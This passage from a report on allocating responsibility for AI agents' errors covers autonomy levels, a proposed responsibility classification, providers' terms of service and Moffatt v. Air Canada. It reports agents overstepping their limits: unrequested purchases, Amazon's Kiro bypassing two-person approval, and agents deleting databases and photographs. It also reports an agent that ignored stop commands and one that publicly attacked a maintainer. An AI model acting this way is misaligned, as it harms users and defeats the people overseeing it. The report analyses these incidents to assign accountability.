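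Even schemes that mention accountability assign it differently at the top level. Interface would place more of the liability for a Level 5 agent on its developer, while Zheng and colleagues hold the organisation that delegates authority to an A5 system accountable for it. This is partly because Zheng and colleagues write about systems inside their own company, where there may be no separate provider. But a buyer who knew only that an agent was "Level 5" could not tell which rule applied.

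### The case for levels

Levels of capability and autonomy have an advantage over duties written in a contract, because anyone with access to an agent can test it. They can give it tasks, count how many it completes and record how often it asks for help. The provider's terms don't contain this information. However, testing for autonomy is less developed than testing for capability. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and developers' comments rather than experiments. They also gave many products a range, such as Levels 2 to 4 for ChatGPT Agent, because one product can both answer a simple question and go shopping.

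Levels also make products easier to compare. Staufer and colleagues found that chat assistants mostly operated at Levels 1 to 3, while browser agents reached Levels 4 and 5 and gave users little chance to intervene. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy had published safety evaluations that covered the agent itself. A regulator could use such a comparison to decide which products to examine first.

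Finally, organisations can link levels to risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for assessing agents that companies build for themselves, combines Feng and colleagues' levels with stricter controls as autonomy rises. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, head of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, sets out six draft levels. He suggests that a business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent, while a Level 4 agent should need an executive's approval. He adds that autonomy alone does not determine risk, since an agent making payments is more dangerous than one making easily reversible changes.

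Level numbers are not comparable between schemes. Reavis places an agent that needs approval for every action at Level 1 and one that needs approval only for a whole plan at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues place the approver role at Level 4. Reavis also leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

### Where user roles come close to responsibilities

Some schemes already come close to describing duties. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats a version of Feng and colleagues' levels as determining "who is accountable for decisions, and how errors are surfaced and corrected". This reading works best when a role includes a definite task. If an agent shows its user a payment and waits, the user's role is to assess that payment. A contract or an employer could easily make that a duty.

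*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further for agents that manage and analyse data. At Level 1, people are responsible for verifying the agent's outputs. At Level 3 they supervise the agent, and at Level 4 they "delegate full responsibility and become onlookers". People have a clear duty to check at the lower levels, but Level 4 passes the responsibility to software, so some person or company still has to take it on, as with Koopman's "automated" cars.

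User roles also help show which duties are realistic. Nobody can reasonably expect an observer to prevent a bad payment that the agent never presents for approval.

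## How would a classification by responsibility work?

A classification by responsibility would sort agent products by who has to deal with each error the agent can make. No standard version exists. *Responsibility is the Human Moat* (Bach, 2026) comes closest to stating the idea directly. James Bach, a software tester, and his two co-authors argue that the central issue with AI is responsibility rather than quality. Any tool will sometimes fail, however good it is, and a business has to know whose problem the failure is and who will fix it. An agent that got 99.9% of its actions right would still make two or three mistakes a year for a household that gave it 200 actions a month.

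Other works supply parts of the classification. Lee and colleagues want organisations to decide, before they deploy an AI system, where it sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs and what those people will need. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that we should ask who authorised an agent, what it had permission to do, who can stop it and who will answer for any harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to AI as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. None of these works sorts products by who has to catch the errors. The classification that combines their ideas is this report's synthesis, as are its five kinds of error and six arrangements.

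### Five kinds of error

An agent can misunderstand its goal and do the wrong job well. It can make a false statement to its user or someone else. It can take a wrong action even though it understood the job and had permission, such as paying the plumber's second invoice. It can also exceed its permission or fail to do something it should have done.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents involving chatbots and agents into 12 kinds of failure. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the system went further than its user had asked. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The incidents come from public databases that rely on news reports, so the numbers do not show how often agents fail. None of the 12 kinds is a plain omission, such as an agent failing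 to pay a bill, possibly because few reporters hear about such cases.

Some of the 12 kinds are mistakes, while others are failures to deal with a mistake, such as not noticing it in time or not being able to undo it. We need to separate the two to assign duties, because the person who could have stopped a mistake may not be the one who can repair it.

### Who notices, stops, repairs and pays

A classification by responsibility would identify who must notice each error, who can stop it, who must repair it, and who bears the loss. Most of this comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company has set up the agent as well as on the underlying model. The classification adds people's duties to their description of what people can do.

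The question about loss comes from liability law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that under American law, someone who delegates work to an agent may have to pay if they chose it carelessly or failed to supervise it. The provider may have to pay if the product was defective.

The table answers the four questions for the household agent under the check-later arrangement, in which the agent acts without asking and the householder reviews a list of its actions.

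| Error | Example | Who must notice it | Who can stop it | Who must repair it | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Asked to "sort out" the internet contract, the agent cancels it | Householder | Nobody, before the cancellation goes out | Householder, by asking the supplier to restore the contract | Householder |
| False statement | The agent tells a babysitter that the family needs them on Saturday, when it does not | Householder | Nobody, before the message goes out | Householder, by correcting the message | Babysitter, who turns down other work |
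| Wrong action | The agent pays the plumber twice | Householder | Nobody, before the payment | Householder, by asking the plumber for a refund | Householder |
| Action beyond permission | Asked for the price of a sofa, the agent buys it | Householder | Provider, if it blocks purchases that nobody requested | Householder, by returning the sofa | Householder |
| Omission | The agent does not pay the electricity bill | Householder | Householder, by paying before the due date | Householder | Householder, who pays a late fee |

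The householder has to notice all five errors but has a fair chance of noticing only some of them. The cancelled contract and the sofa are easy to spot on the list. The electricity bill does not appear there, because a list of actions leaves out whatever the agent failed to do. To find that error, the householder would also need a list of the bills that were due.

The plumber's second payment is on the list, but the entry looks the same whether the plumber came once or twice. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If two situations leave identical records and only one contains an error, no monitor can reliably tell them apart from the record alone, and adding monitors that read the same record does not help. For example, a reader has to search for a paper cited in a bibliography to find out whether the reference is made up. Whoever must notice the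 double payment therefore needs information from outside the agent's records, such as the householder's memory or the plumber's diary.

The babysitter cannot see the list and never agreed to deal with an agent. Wang and colleagues describe a real case like this, in which an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

The answers depend on the arrangement. Under ask-first, the householder can stop the cancellation, the message, the payment and the sofa purchase, because the agent must request approval for each. But if the agent misses a bill, it sends no request about it. Under provider-checks, the provider has to notice all five errors, and would have to ask the householder what "sort out" meant. Any loss still falls on the same person at first.

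### Six arrangements

Two choices produce the main arrangements: who has to notice the errors, and when they look.

| Arrangement | Who must notice errors, and when | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| User checks every output | User, before using it | The agent drafts emails, and the householder reads and sends them |
| User approves when asked | User, for the action in the request | The agent asks before paying an invoice |
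| User supervises | User, while the work is going on | The householder watches the agent book a trip, ready to stop it |
| User reviews afterwards | User, once the work is finished | The householder goes through the week's payments |
| Professional vouches for the result | A licensed professional, before others rely on it | An accountant checks and signs the tax return that the agent prepared |
| Company answers for the result | Deployer or provider, at whatever point it has promised to check | The provider looks for duplicate payments and recovers the money |

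A user who checks every output and one who approves when asked both act before the agent's work takes effect. They differ in who decides that a check is needed. An approver relies on the product to recognise a risky action and ask about it, as Koopman's deciders do, so the approver isn't responsible for actions the product doesn't ask about. Nobody is responsible for those actions unless the duty is given to someone else. For example, OpenAI lets the builders of its workspace agents choose "Always ask" or "Never ask" for actions that change something in an app, and in some apps set a different rule for particular actions. If an agent asks before deleting a file but not before editing one, the team also needs somebody to review the edits.

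A professional's duty comes from the rules of the profession rather than the product, and others, such as the tax authorities, rely on the professional's signature. The client no longer has to spot mistakes about tax law but still has to supply the right receipts.

A company that answers for the result may have promised to look for errors, to pay for them, or both. A provider that offers refunds but leaves customers to find the mistakes has accepted liability without the duty to catch errors. Naming only "the company" also doesn't tell its employees which of them is responsible. For small and medium-sized firms, *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes making the business owner accountable for monitoring the agent's quality and whoever runs IT or security accountable for responding to incidents.

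Bach and his co-authors seem to rule out leaving responsibility with a company. They hold that only a natural person can bear responsibility, and that whoever operates an agent is always responsible for what it does. But they also allow people to share or delegate responsibility under a clear protocol. The arrangement in which the provider checks for errors would fit their principles if particular employees accepted that job.

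*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a similar classification from the OECD, which sorts AI incidents by who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed: nobody, someone monitoring, someone approving each case, or someone using the system as a tool. Like the autonomy levels, this classification would usually group check-later with provider-checks, because the payments go out before anyone looks at them. But the paper's rule that the person harmed never counts as the human check is useful for assigning duties. Under that rule, a provider could not argue that the babysitter should have queried the message.

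Duties are often shared, which seems to be a problem for a scheme that tries to give each one an owner. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracks the errors of a team of one person and several AI agents across three experiments. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, finding or fixing the error. The person caught an agent's error in 8% to 18% of corrections but fixed only one error in all three experiments. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) warns that when responsibility is spread out like this, it is hard to determine who should answer if a problem persists.

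The solution is to split a shared duty until each part has an owner. For the plumber's invoice, the provider could be required to flag any two payments of the same sum to the same firm, and the householder to confirm whether the plumber came twice. Software can do the flagging, just as the agents in the X-ray team caught many errors, but the provider would be responsible for whether it works.

### Tests for a sound assignment

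An assignment is sound if it is written down, the person assigned knows about it, and it matches what that person can see and control. Several authors support each of these tests, but the set of three is a synthesis.

Koch and Wellbrock recommend a one-page "agent charter" as the written record. It lists the agent's purpose, users and data, what it may and must not do, its human owner, and how to shut it down. Schiavi similarly thinks the owner should specify which kinds of message an agent can send, to whom and for what purpose, and when it must stop or ask, rather than just write that it "can use email". A household could write that its agent may pay bills of up to $300 from existing suppliers, and that the householder will check the payments every Sunday. Koch and Wellbrock's charter does not require anyone to look for omissions, so a household or firm should add that.

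Writing down a duty achieves little if the person who has it doesn't know about it. Suppose the builder of a workspace agent changes its email setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". The colleagues who use the agent may still expect to see each email before it goes out, and may assume someone is reading them. Outsiders also need to know whom to contact. Schiavi wants each agent to have a publicly named owner, partly because of what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a programming library. After he rejected an agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him. The person responsible for the agent later got in touch, but anonymously.

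Duties can change while an agent is in use, as the workspace example shows, and even within a single task. An agent that compares internet contracts produces a report for the householder to check, but if it goes on to sign a contract, the householder should have to approve that first. It therefore makes more sense to assign duties to types of action than to a whole product. The drawback is that a buyer gets a short list of arrangements instead of a single label.

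If nobody reassigns the duties when the work changes, a check can disappear. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights when assigned to fix a bug. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but the engineer's rights let the agent bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

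The hardest test to pass is whether the duty matches what the person can see and control. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to evidence, training, and the authority to reject or correct the output. Without these, they write, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, similarly says that users can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control.

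Several of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected fail this test in different ways:

- A user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to tidy a computer desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.
- A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to react.
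- A researcher saw her agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, more than 200 emails had gone.

In the last case, the researcher noticed the error and tried to stop it, so she did everything a supervisor's duty could require. The product did not give her a working control.

A person may also have all the right controls but too little time to use them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines software firms in which agents write code and people approve it. When decisions arrive far faster than a person can properly check them, the reviewer still has the authority to approve each one but no longer has the capacity to understand it. The paper calls this a "responsibility vacuum" if nobody else has both the authority and the capacity.

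If the householder in the ask-first arrangement needs two minutes to check a request properly and can spare three hours a month, *H* is 90 requests a month, while *G* is 200. The householder can refuse any of the 200 requests but has time to check fewer than half of them properly. Romanchuk and Bondar expect a reviewer in this position to rely on whatever signs are quickest to read, such as a row of passed automatic tests. They think adding more tests can make this worse, because it gives the reviewer more reasons not to look at the code.

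They argue from a model rather than from measurements, and they limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. They suggest, as one remedy, making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. The householder could approve a weekly grocery budget instead of each purchase, which would leave more time for the invoices. The householder would then be responsible for setting a sensible budget, but not for catching every wrong brand of coffee.

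The tests also help answer the objection that a company can choose whichever label suits it, as carmakers can with the Level 2 loophole. Suppose a provider advertises that users approve all purchases, but its agent buys first and then sends a notification. Anyone who tries the product can see that users review purchases only afterwards. Likewise, a request to pay the plumber that does not show the earlier payment gives the householder little information to judge by, whatever the provider calls it. Outsiders will find it harder to verify an arrangement in which the company does the checking, because they cannot see its staff or its monitoring. Even after a misleading label is exposed, a buyer, a regulator or a court still has to act on the mismatch.

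### How capability limits the choice

An agent's capability still limits which duties anyone can realistically carry out. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 100 everyday tasks. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, which is behind OpenAI's dots, passed 62.5% of its attempts. If a household agent failed at the same rate, 75 of its 200 monthly actions would go wrong. A provider would struggle to answer for so many errors, and a householder who had to find them all might prefer to do the chores without the agent. The comparison is harsh, because ShellBench's tasks involve messy files and conflicting sources, while much of a household agent's work is as simple as ordering milk.

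An agent can also get the right result in the wrong way. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agent committed a safety failure in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs with a correct result, or about one in ten. A user who reviews only the finished work would miss many of these failures, so the duty may have to include checking how the agent did the work.

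Li and colleagues provide a way to calculate how often somebody has to check. Suppose that each step an agent takes has at least a probability *p* of being right, provided the earlier steps were right. The probability that *L* steps in a row are all right is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. If we want that probability to stay at or above a target, *τ*, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

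*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down to a whole number.

With *p* at 95% and a target of 50%, this allows 13 steps between checks. A household would probably want better odds. For a 90% chance of no errors between checks, somebody would have to check a 95% reliable agent every two steps, a 99% reliable one every 10, and a 99.9% reliable one every 105. If each of the 200 monthly actions is one step, that means about 100, 20, and 2 checks a month, respectively.

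The calculation works only if someone knows how reliable the agent is at that kind of task, and it covers only the errors made between checks, not whether the checker will find them. Li and colleagues add that a check should come before any irreversible action, even if no check is due yet.

How much checking a task needs also depends on more than the AI's capability. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, sets an agent's autonomy according to four factors: how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed that type of task so far. A well-defined, easily verified task with a proven AI gets the highest tier, Tier 4, if errors would do little harm, but only Tier 2 if they could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences. If the output is hard to verify and an error would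 be serious, the framework restricts the use of AI however good its record is. By that standard, a household agent that had ordered groceries without error for years would still need a separate record of handling payments well before it could pay the plumber independently.

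## What do terms of service require of the user?

Anyone who signs up for an agent accepts the provider's terms of service, a standard contract they cannot negotiate. For most personal users, these terms are the only document that assigns the duty to check the agent's work. A court may refuse to enforce some clauses, but a user who ignores them takes a risk.

### OpenAI's rules for dots

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain rules for particular features, which override the company's main contracts if they conflict. Section 14 covers dots. OpenAI added this section on 30 September, the day after it launched dots, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that automatically tracks changes to companies' terms. The current version dates from 13 November, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet.

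Under Section 14, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and they are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on their behalf. They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing what the dot does and writes. They are also responsible for its transactions, and must give it suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts, and promptly report any error to the bank or payment company.

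The user has to look for errors at every stage, by approving actions when the dot asks and reviewing its work afterwards. Nothing in section 14 requires OpenAI to do the same. The word "appropriate" lets a householder reasonably check a milk order less closely than a plumber's invoice, but OpenAI sets no minimum level of checking. A householder who reads through the payments once a month and misses the second $240 payment cannot know whether they have met the duty.

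Overseeing a dot well might not help users much, because section 14 makes them responsible for its actions either way. They must catch its errors and are accountable for any they miss.

Section 14 deals with some kinds of error better than others. Clear instructions make a dot less likely to misread its goal, and a user who reviews its messages may find a false statement. Section 14 is less clear when the dot exceeds its permission. If a user asked only for the price of a sofa and the dot bought it, OpenAI could argue that the dot acted on the user's behalf, and the user could reply that they never authorised a purchase. Section 14 does not mention omissions, although a user who monitors their bank account may notice that the electricity bill has not been paid.

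Users take on further duties when they connect a dot to other software. OpenAI tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects ten of the roughly 4,000 available apps therefore has about 20 more documents to read. OpenAI may review the apps itself but accepts no obligation to do so.

### From checking answers to checking actions

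OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the main contract for American consumers, took effect on 1 January, nine months before dots existed. It requires users to evaluate the AI's output for accuracy and suitability before they use or share it. This works for a chatbot, whose answers have no effect until the user acts on them, but works badly for an agent that acts without asking. The householder can evaluate the plumber's second payment only after the money has gone. Section 14 fills this gap by adding a duty to oversee actions.

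Anthropic's main contract, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025), defines "Actions" as steps that Anthropic's AI, Claude, takes on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. Users are responsible for all Actions and accept that these may contain errors or not work as intended. They also accept that they should not rely on an Action without independently confirming its accuracy. In an earlier version, Anthropic asked users to confirm only Claude's outputs.

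To confirm a payment "independently", a householder who reads "plumber paid, $240" in the agent's own list would also have to remember the visit or call the plumber. Doing this for 200 actions a month would take about as long as doing the chores, so few users are likely to follow the clause strictly.

Providers also forbid some uses, and the user has to make sure the agent avoids them. OpenAI bans using output about a person for decisions that could affect that person legally or materially, for example in employment, housing or credit. A parent who has a dot choose between three babysitters may be breaking this rule. Anthropic prohibits users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities.

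### Google, xAI and Microsoft

Other large providers give users much the same responsibility. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users duties such as loyalty and care, reviewed the terms of four consumer products in April 2026: Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It sorted terms into four groups:

- Terms that expressly deny that the company acts as the user's agent or owes them special loyalty.
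- Terms that leave the risk with the user without expressly accepting any duty of loyalty.
- Terms that do neither of these clearly.
- Terms in which the provider accepts defined duties, such as care, obedience or asking for confirmation.

All four products fell into the second group, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google provides Gemini "as is", without any promise about its quality, and warns users not to treat its output as professional advice. People use Grok at their own risk, and xAI forbids them to use it for "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's safety, legal rights or well-being. The survey predates dots, so it does not cover section 14, but OpenAI's new rules follow the same pattern.

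Microsoft's consumer terms for its assistant, Copilot, once described it as being for "entertainment purposes only", wording that Microsoft has since replaced. Read literally, the clause implied that users should not use Copilot for anything important enough to need checking. It did not require them to check Copilot's work.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers the terms of six AI services: Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, the Chinese service DeepSeek, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Two people used a list of 59 questions to examine copies of each service's terms dated 6 November 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU.

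All six companies made users solely responsible for ensuring that the AI's outputs followed the company's rules, and liable for those outputs. None explained how users could ensure this or promised that the service would be accurate. Every company except Google also banned reverse engineering, so their users may not take the system apart to learn why it produced a bad result. Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers have responsibilities they cannot carry out without breaking the terms.

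That conclusion is more convincing for some errors than for others. Pandit and colleagues are mainly concerned with forbidden content, such as text that infringes someone's copyright, which a user may be unable to recognise. But a user can see that an agent has booked the wrong date without understanding the model.

Customers who catch an error are not always free to report it. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to.

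### A $1,500 mistake

Suppose a user who pays $20 a month asks an agent to book a hotel for a weekend in June, and the agent books a weekend in July instead, at a non-refundable price of $1,500. Anthropic's US terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. Six months at $20 comes to $120, so the user would lose at least $1,380.

The table compares the limits for someone who has subscribed for at least a year. Google's figures come from the Loyal Agents survey.

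| Provider | Limit on liability, whichever is greater | Limit at $20 a month | Smallest loss to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100 | $120 | $1,380 |
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100 | $240 | $1,260 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 | $1,260 |

A user who joined a month ago would be covered for up to $100 by Anthropic or OpenAI. To be covered for the full $1,500, they would need to have been paying Anthropic $250 a month or OpenAI $125. The limits depend on the subscription price, not on how much the agent can spend.

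These amounts are also maximums, and the user may get nothing. Anthropic excludes liability for both direct and indirect losses, as far as the law allows. OpenAI excludes only indirect and similar losses, and the price of the room may not be one of them. But the user would still have to show that OpenAI was at fault, despite having agreed that its output may be wrong and that the user is responsible for what a dot does. Anthropic's limit covers all of a user's claims together, so a second wrong booking would not entitle the user to another $120.

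Making a claim takes effort too. Anthropic's American users must sue in San Francisco, which hardly makes sense for $120. OpenAI allows individual claims in small claims courts but otherwise requires arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account.

The user may have a better chance with the hotel or the card company. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that purchases through Wallet keep the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Under section 14, the user must raise the dispute. But the card company may decide this dispute is ineligible, because the user approved the payment and the hotel is ready to provide the room.

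Anthropic's American terms go further by requiring consumers to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses and legal costs, against claims arising from their use of the service, including Claude's Actions. If the babysitter who lost work over an agent's false message sued Anthropic, the company could ask the family that used the agent to pay its lawyers. The terms set no limit on what the family might owe, although they do limit what Anthropic might owe the family. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and other organisations.

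### British and European versions

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for users in the UK, the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland. These terms barely change the user's duties, but the provider accepts more liability. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover all three regions, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have one further edition for the UK and another for the EEA and Switzerland.

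| Terms | Limit on liability to consumers, whichever is greater | Must consumers indemnify the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | 12 months' fees or $100 | No |
| OpenAI, EEA, Switzerland and UK | No fixed sum | No |
| Anthropic, US | 6 months' fees or $100 | Yes |
| Anthropic, UK | 6 months' fees or £100, with exceptions | No |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | 6 months' fees or €100, with exceptions | No |

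OpenAI's European users, like its American ones, must evaluate output and are bound by section 14. But OpenAI promises the Europeans "reasonable skill and care" and does not exclude responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses that it causes. A company that sells a booking agent can surely foresee that it will sometimes book the wrong weekend, so a user in Dublin could ask for the full cost of the room. OpenAI could reply that the user caused the loss by failing to oversee the dot, and its European terms do not settle who would be right.

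In the UK, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or by breaking its own terms, but usually only up to the limit. One exception is a paying subscriber's right to a service of satisfactory quality. A British user with the wrong hotel booking would therefore want to argue that the service was faulty, since they might recover little more than £100 through an ordinary claim for the loss.

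These protections are for consumers, and a person can lose them by using the agent for business. If the user in Dublin runs a small business and has a dot send its invoices, OpenAI's addendum for business use applies. It restores the limit of 12 months' fees or $100 and requires businesses to indemnify OpenAI. Anthropic does not allow British and European consumers to use their accounts for business, and accepts no liability for lost profits.

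### Business contracts and copyright

Companies that buy AI services sign a different contract. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI made the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether output was accurate and appropriate. The customer was also responsible for everything its employees did under its account. OpenAI did not specify which employee had to check the output, so a firm with a shared agent has to divide that work between the agent's builder and the colleagues who use it.

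Section 14 applies to business customers too. OpenAI has turned dots on by default for Enterprise customers, so a firm may become responsible for a dot's actions before any manager has decided who will oversee it.

OpenAI's business agreement promised customers that the service would work broadly as its documentation described, whereas American consumers receive it "as is". This promise is limited if the documentation warns that an agent can make mistakes. The agreement also limited both sides' liability to 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. According to ConductAtlas, a new version took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept a limit based on 12 months' spending.

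Some contracts require a deployer to pass the duty of checking to its users. In its terms for schools, Anthropic requires them to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently, which leaves the checking to each teacher or pupil.

Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. OpenAI promises to cover the costs if someone sues a customer of its API (the service developers use to build on its models) or of ChatGPT Enterprise for copyright infringement over the AI's output. The May 2025 agreement exempted this promise from the limit on liability. The terms for American consumers do not include the promise.

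Suppose a firm's ChatGPT Enterprise agent writes to a client, quoting a price of $5,000 instead of $50,000 and copying a page from a published report. OpenAI may have to pay if the publisher sues the firm over the copied page, but the firm bears the loss if it has to honour the wrong price, because it was responsible for evaluating the output.

Under its copyright promise, OpenAI does not pay if the customer ignored or switched off OpenAI's safety features, altered the output, used it with another company's products, or should have known it was likely to infringe. The condition about other companies' products could exclude much of what agents do, since they often work through other companies' email and document apps. OpenAI also excludes features that are still in beta testing.

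OpenAI does not explain in its terms why it treats copyright differently. One likely reason is that it chooses its training data and can add filters against copying, while a price depends on what the customer told the agent. Large customers may also have refused to buy without protection. The promise shows that a provider can accept responsibility for one type of error, as long as the customer leaves the safeguards on.

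### Marketing claims about control

OpenAI's marketing and its contract both describe the user as in control. The company promises that dots keep important decisions "in your hands" and advertises Wallet as requiring a security check for every purchase. OpenAI markets this control as a protection for the user, but in section 14 of the contract it appears to be the reason the user is responsible for what goes wrong.

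Users do control purchases, since they must approve every Wallet payment. But a person can approve a purchase without having judged whether it was the right one. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The user with the July hotel room wanted a hotel and agreed to the price, but never chose July. Section 14 does not separate approving a payment from judging the purchase, and makes users responsible for the whole transaction.

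Users are also likely to approve fewer purchases in future. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to let users delegate more to their agents over time. OpenAI would not need to rewrite section 14, which already makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf, whether or not they approved each one. Users would lose the chance to stop a wrong payment before it is made, but would still have to find it afterwards.

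Section 14 omits some of the protections that OpenAI advertises. It does not oblige the company to maintain its automatic reviews or monitoring, so if the monitoring failed to stop an obviously fraudulent payment, OpenAI would not have broken any promise to an American user in that section.

Most users probably know the marketing better than the contract. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rarely read terms and struggle to understand them when they do. Keeping up with changes is even harder. ConductAtlas lists three updates to OpenAI's Service Terms between 11 September and 17 October, and another followed on 13 November. OpenAI gives consumers 30 days' notice of changes that put them at a material disadvantage, but other changes apply as soon as it posts them. A user may therefore have a written duty to monitor a dot's payments without knowing it.

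A provider could solve part of this problem in the product itself. For example, when a user first connects a bank card, the screen could state that they must check the payments and report any errors to the bank. The user would then know about the duty before the first mistake, though it would be no easier to perform.

### Why providers write such terms

Providers give some of their reasons in the contracts. OpenAI points to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning", which means its models will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic says AI is still becoming more accurate and reliable. It also calls its limits on liability essential and tells American consumers that it would not offer the service on these terms without those limits.

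The hotel booking shows why a provider might want a limit. A $1,500 refund equals 75 months of fees at $20 a month, so if one subscriber in 75 made such a claim each month, refunds would use up all subscription income. Some losses could be far larger. An agent with access to a business account might pay a fraudster's $50,000 invoice. The provider charges both customers for the software and cannot easily predict which will give the agent access to large sums.

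Users also know things that the provider does not. Only the family knows that it meant June, and it can set a spending limit or insist on a refundable room. If the provider paid for every mistake, some users might take less care over their instructions. The provider would also find it hard to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the customer had changed their mind about the holiday.

These are better reasons for limiting what the provider pays than for leaving all the checking to the user. Anthropic could keep its $120 limit and still promise to look for duplicate payments. The family knows which weekend it wanted, but the provider may be better placed to notice that the same software fault is making hundreds of its agents book the wrong month.

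Users can also get better terms from another company without waiting for the large providers to change theirs. Loyal Agents points out that a business that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept defined duties in its own customer contract, even if the model's provider accepts none. For example, a start-up could buy its model from OpenAI on the usual terms, promise households that it will check every invoice for duplicates, and charge extra for this.

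## When does the law override the terms?

A provider's terms of service divide responsibility between the provider and the user, and bind only those two because only they agreed to them. The babysitter who turned down other work because of an agent's false message never agreed that the user is responsible for everything the agent does, or that the provider owes at most $120. The babysitter can sue either of them despite those clauses.

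To win, a third party still needs a legal reason why someone should pay. If the agent offered the babysitter a firm booking and the babysitter accepted, the babysitter may have a contract with the family. Otherwise the babysitter would have to prove negligence, and British and American courts are reluctant to award compensation for negligence to someone who has lost only money. The provider's terms could still decide who pays in the end, since Anthropic's American terms let the company pass the cost of such a claim to the family.

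The terms usually apply between the provider and the user, but some are legally unenforceable, and the law also imposes duties that no contract can remove.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims tribunal, decided who was responsible for a chatbot's false statement to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, even though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

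Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for the fares and the rest for interest and fees.

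Rivers also found that Air Canada, as the deployer, had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt was entitled to rely on it. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

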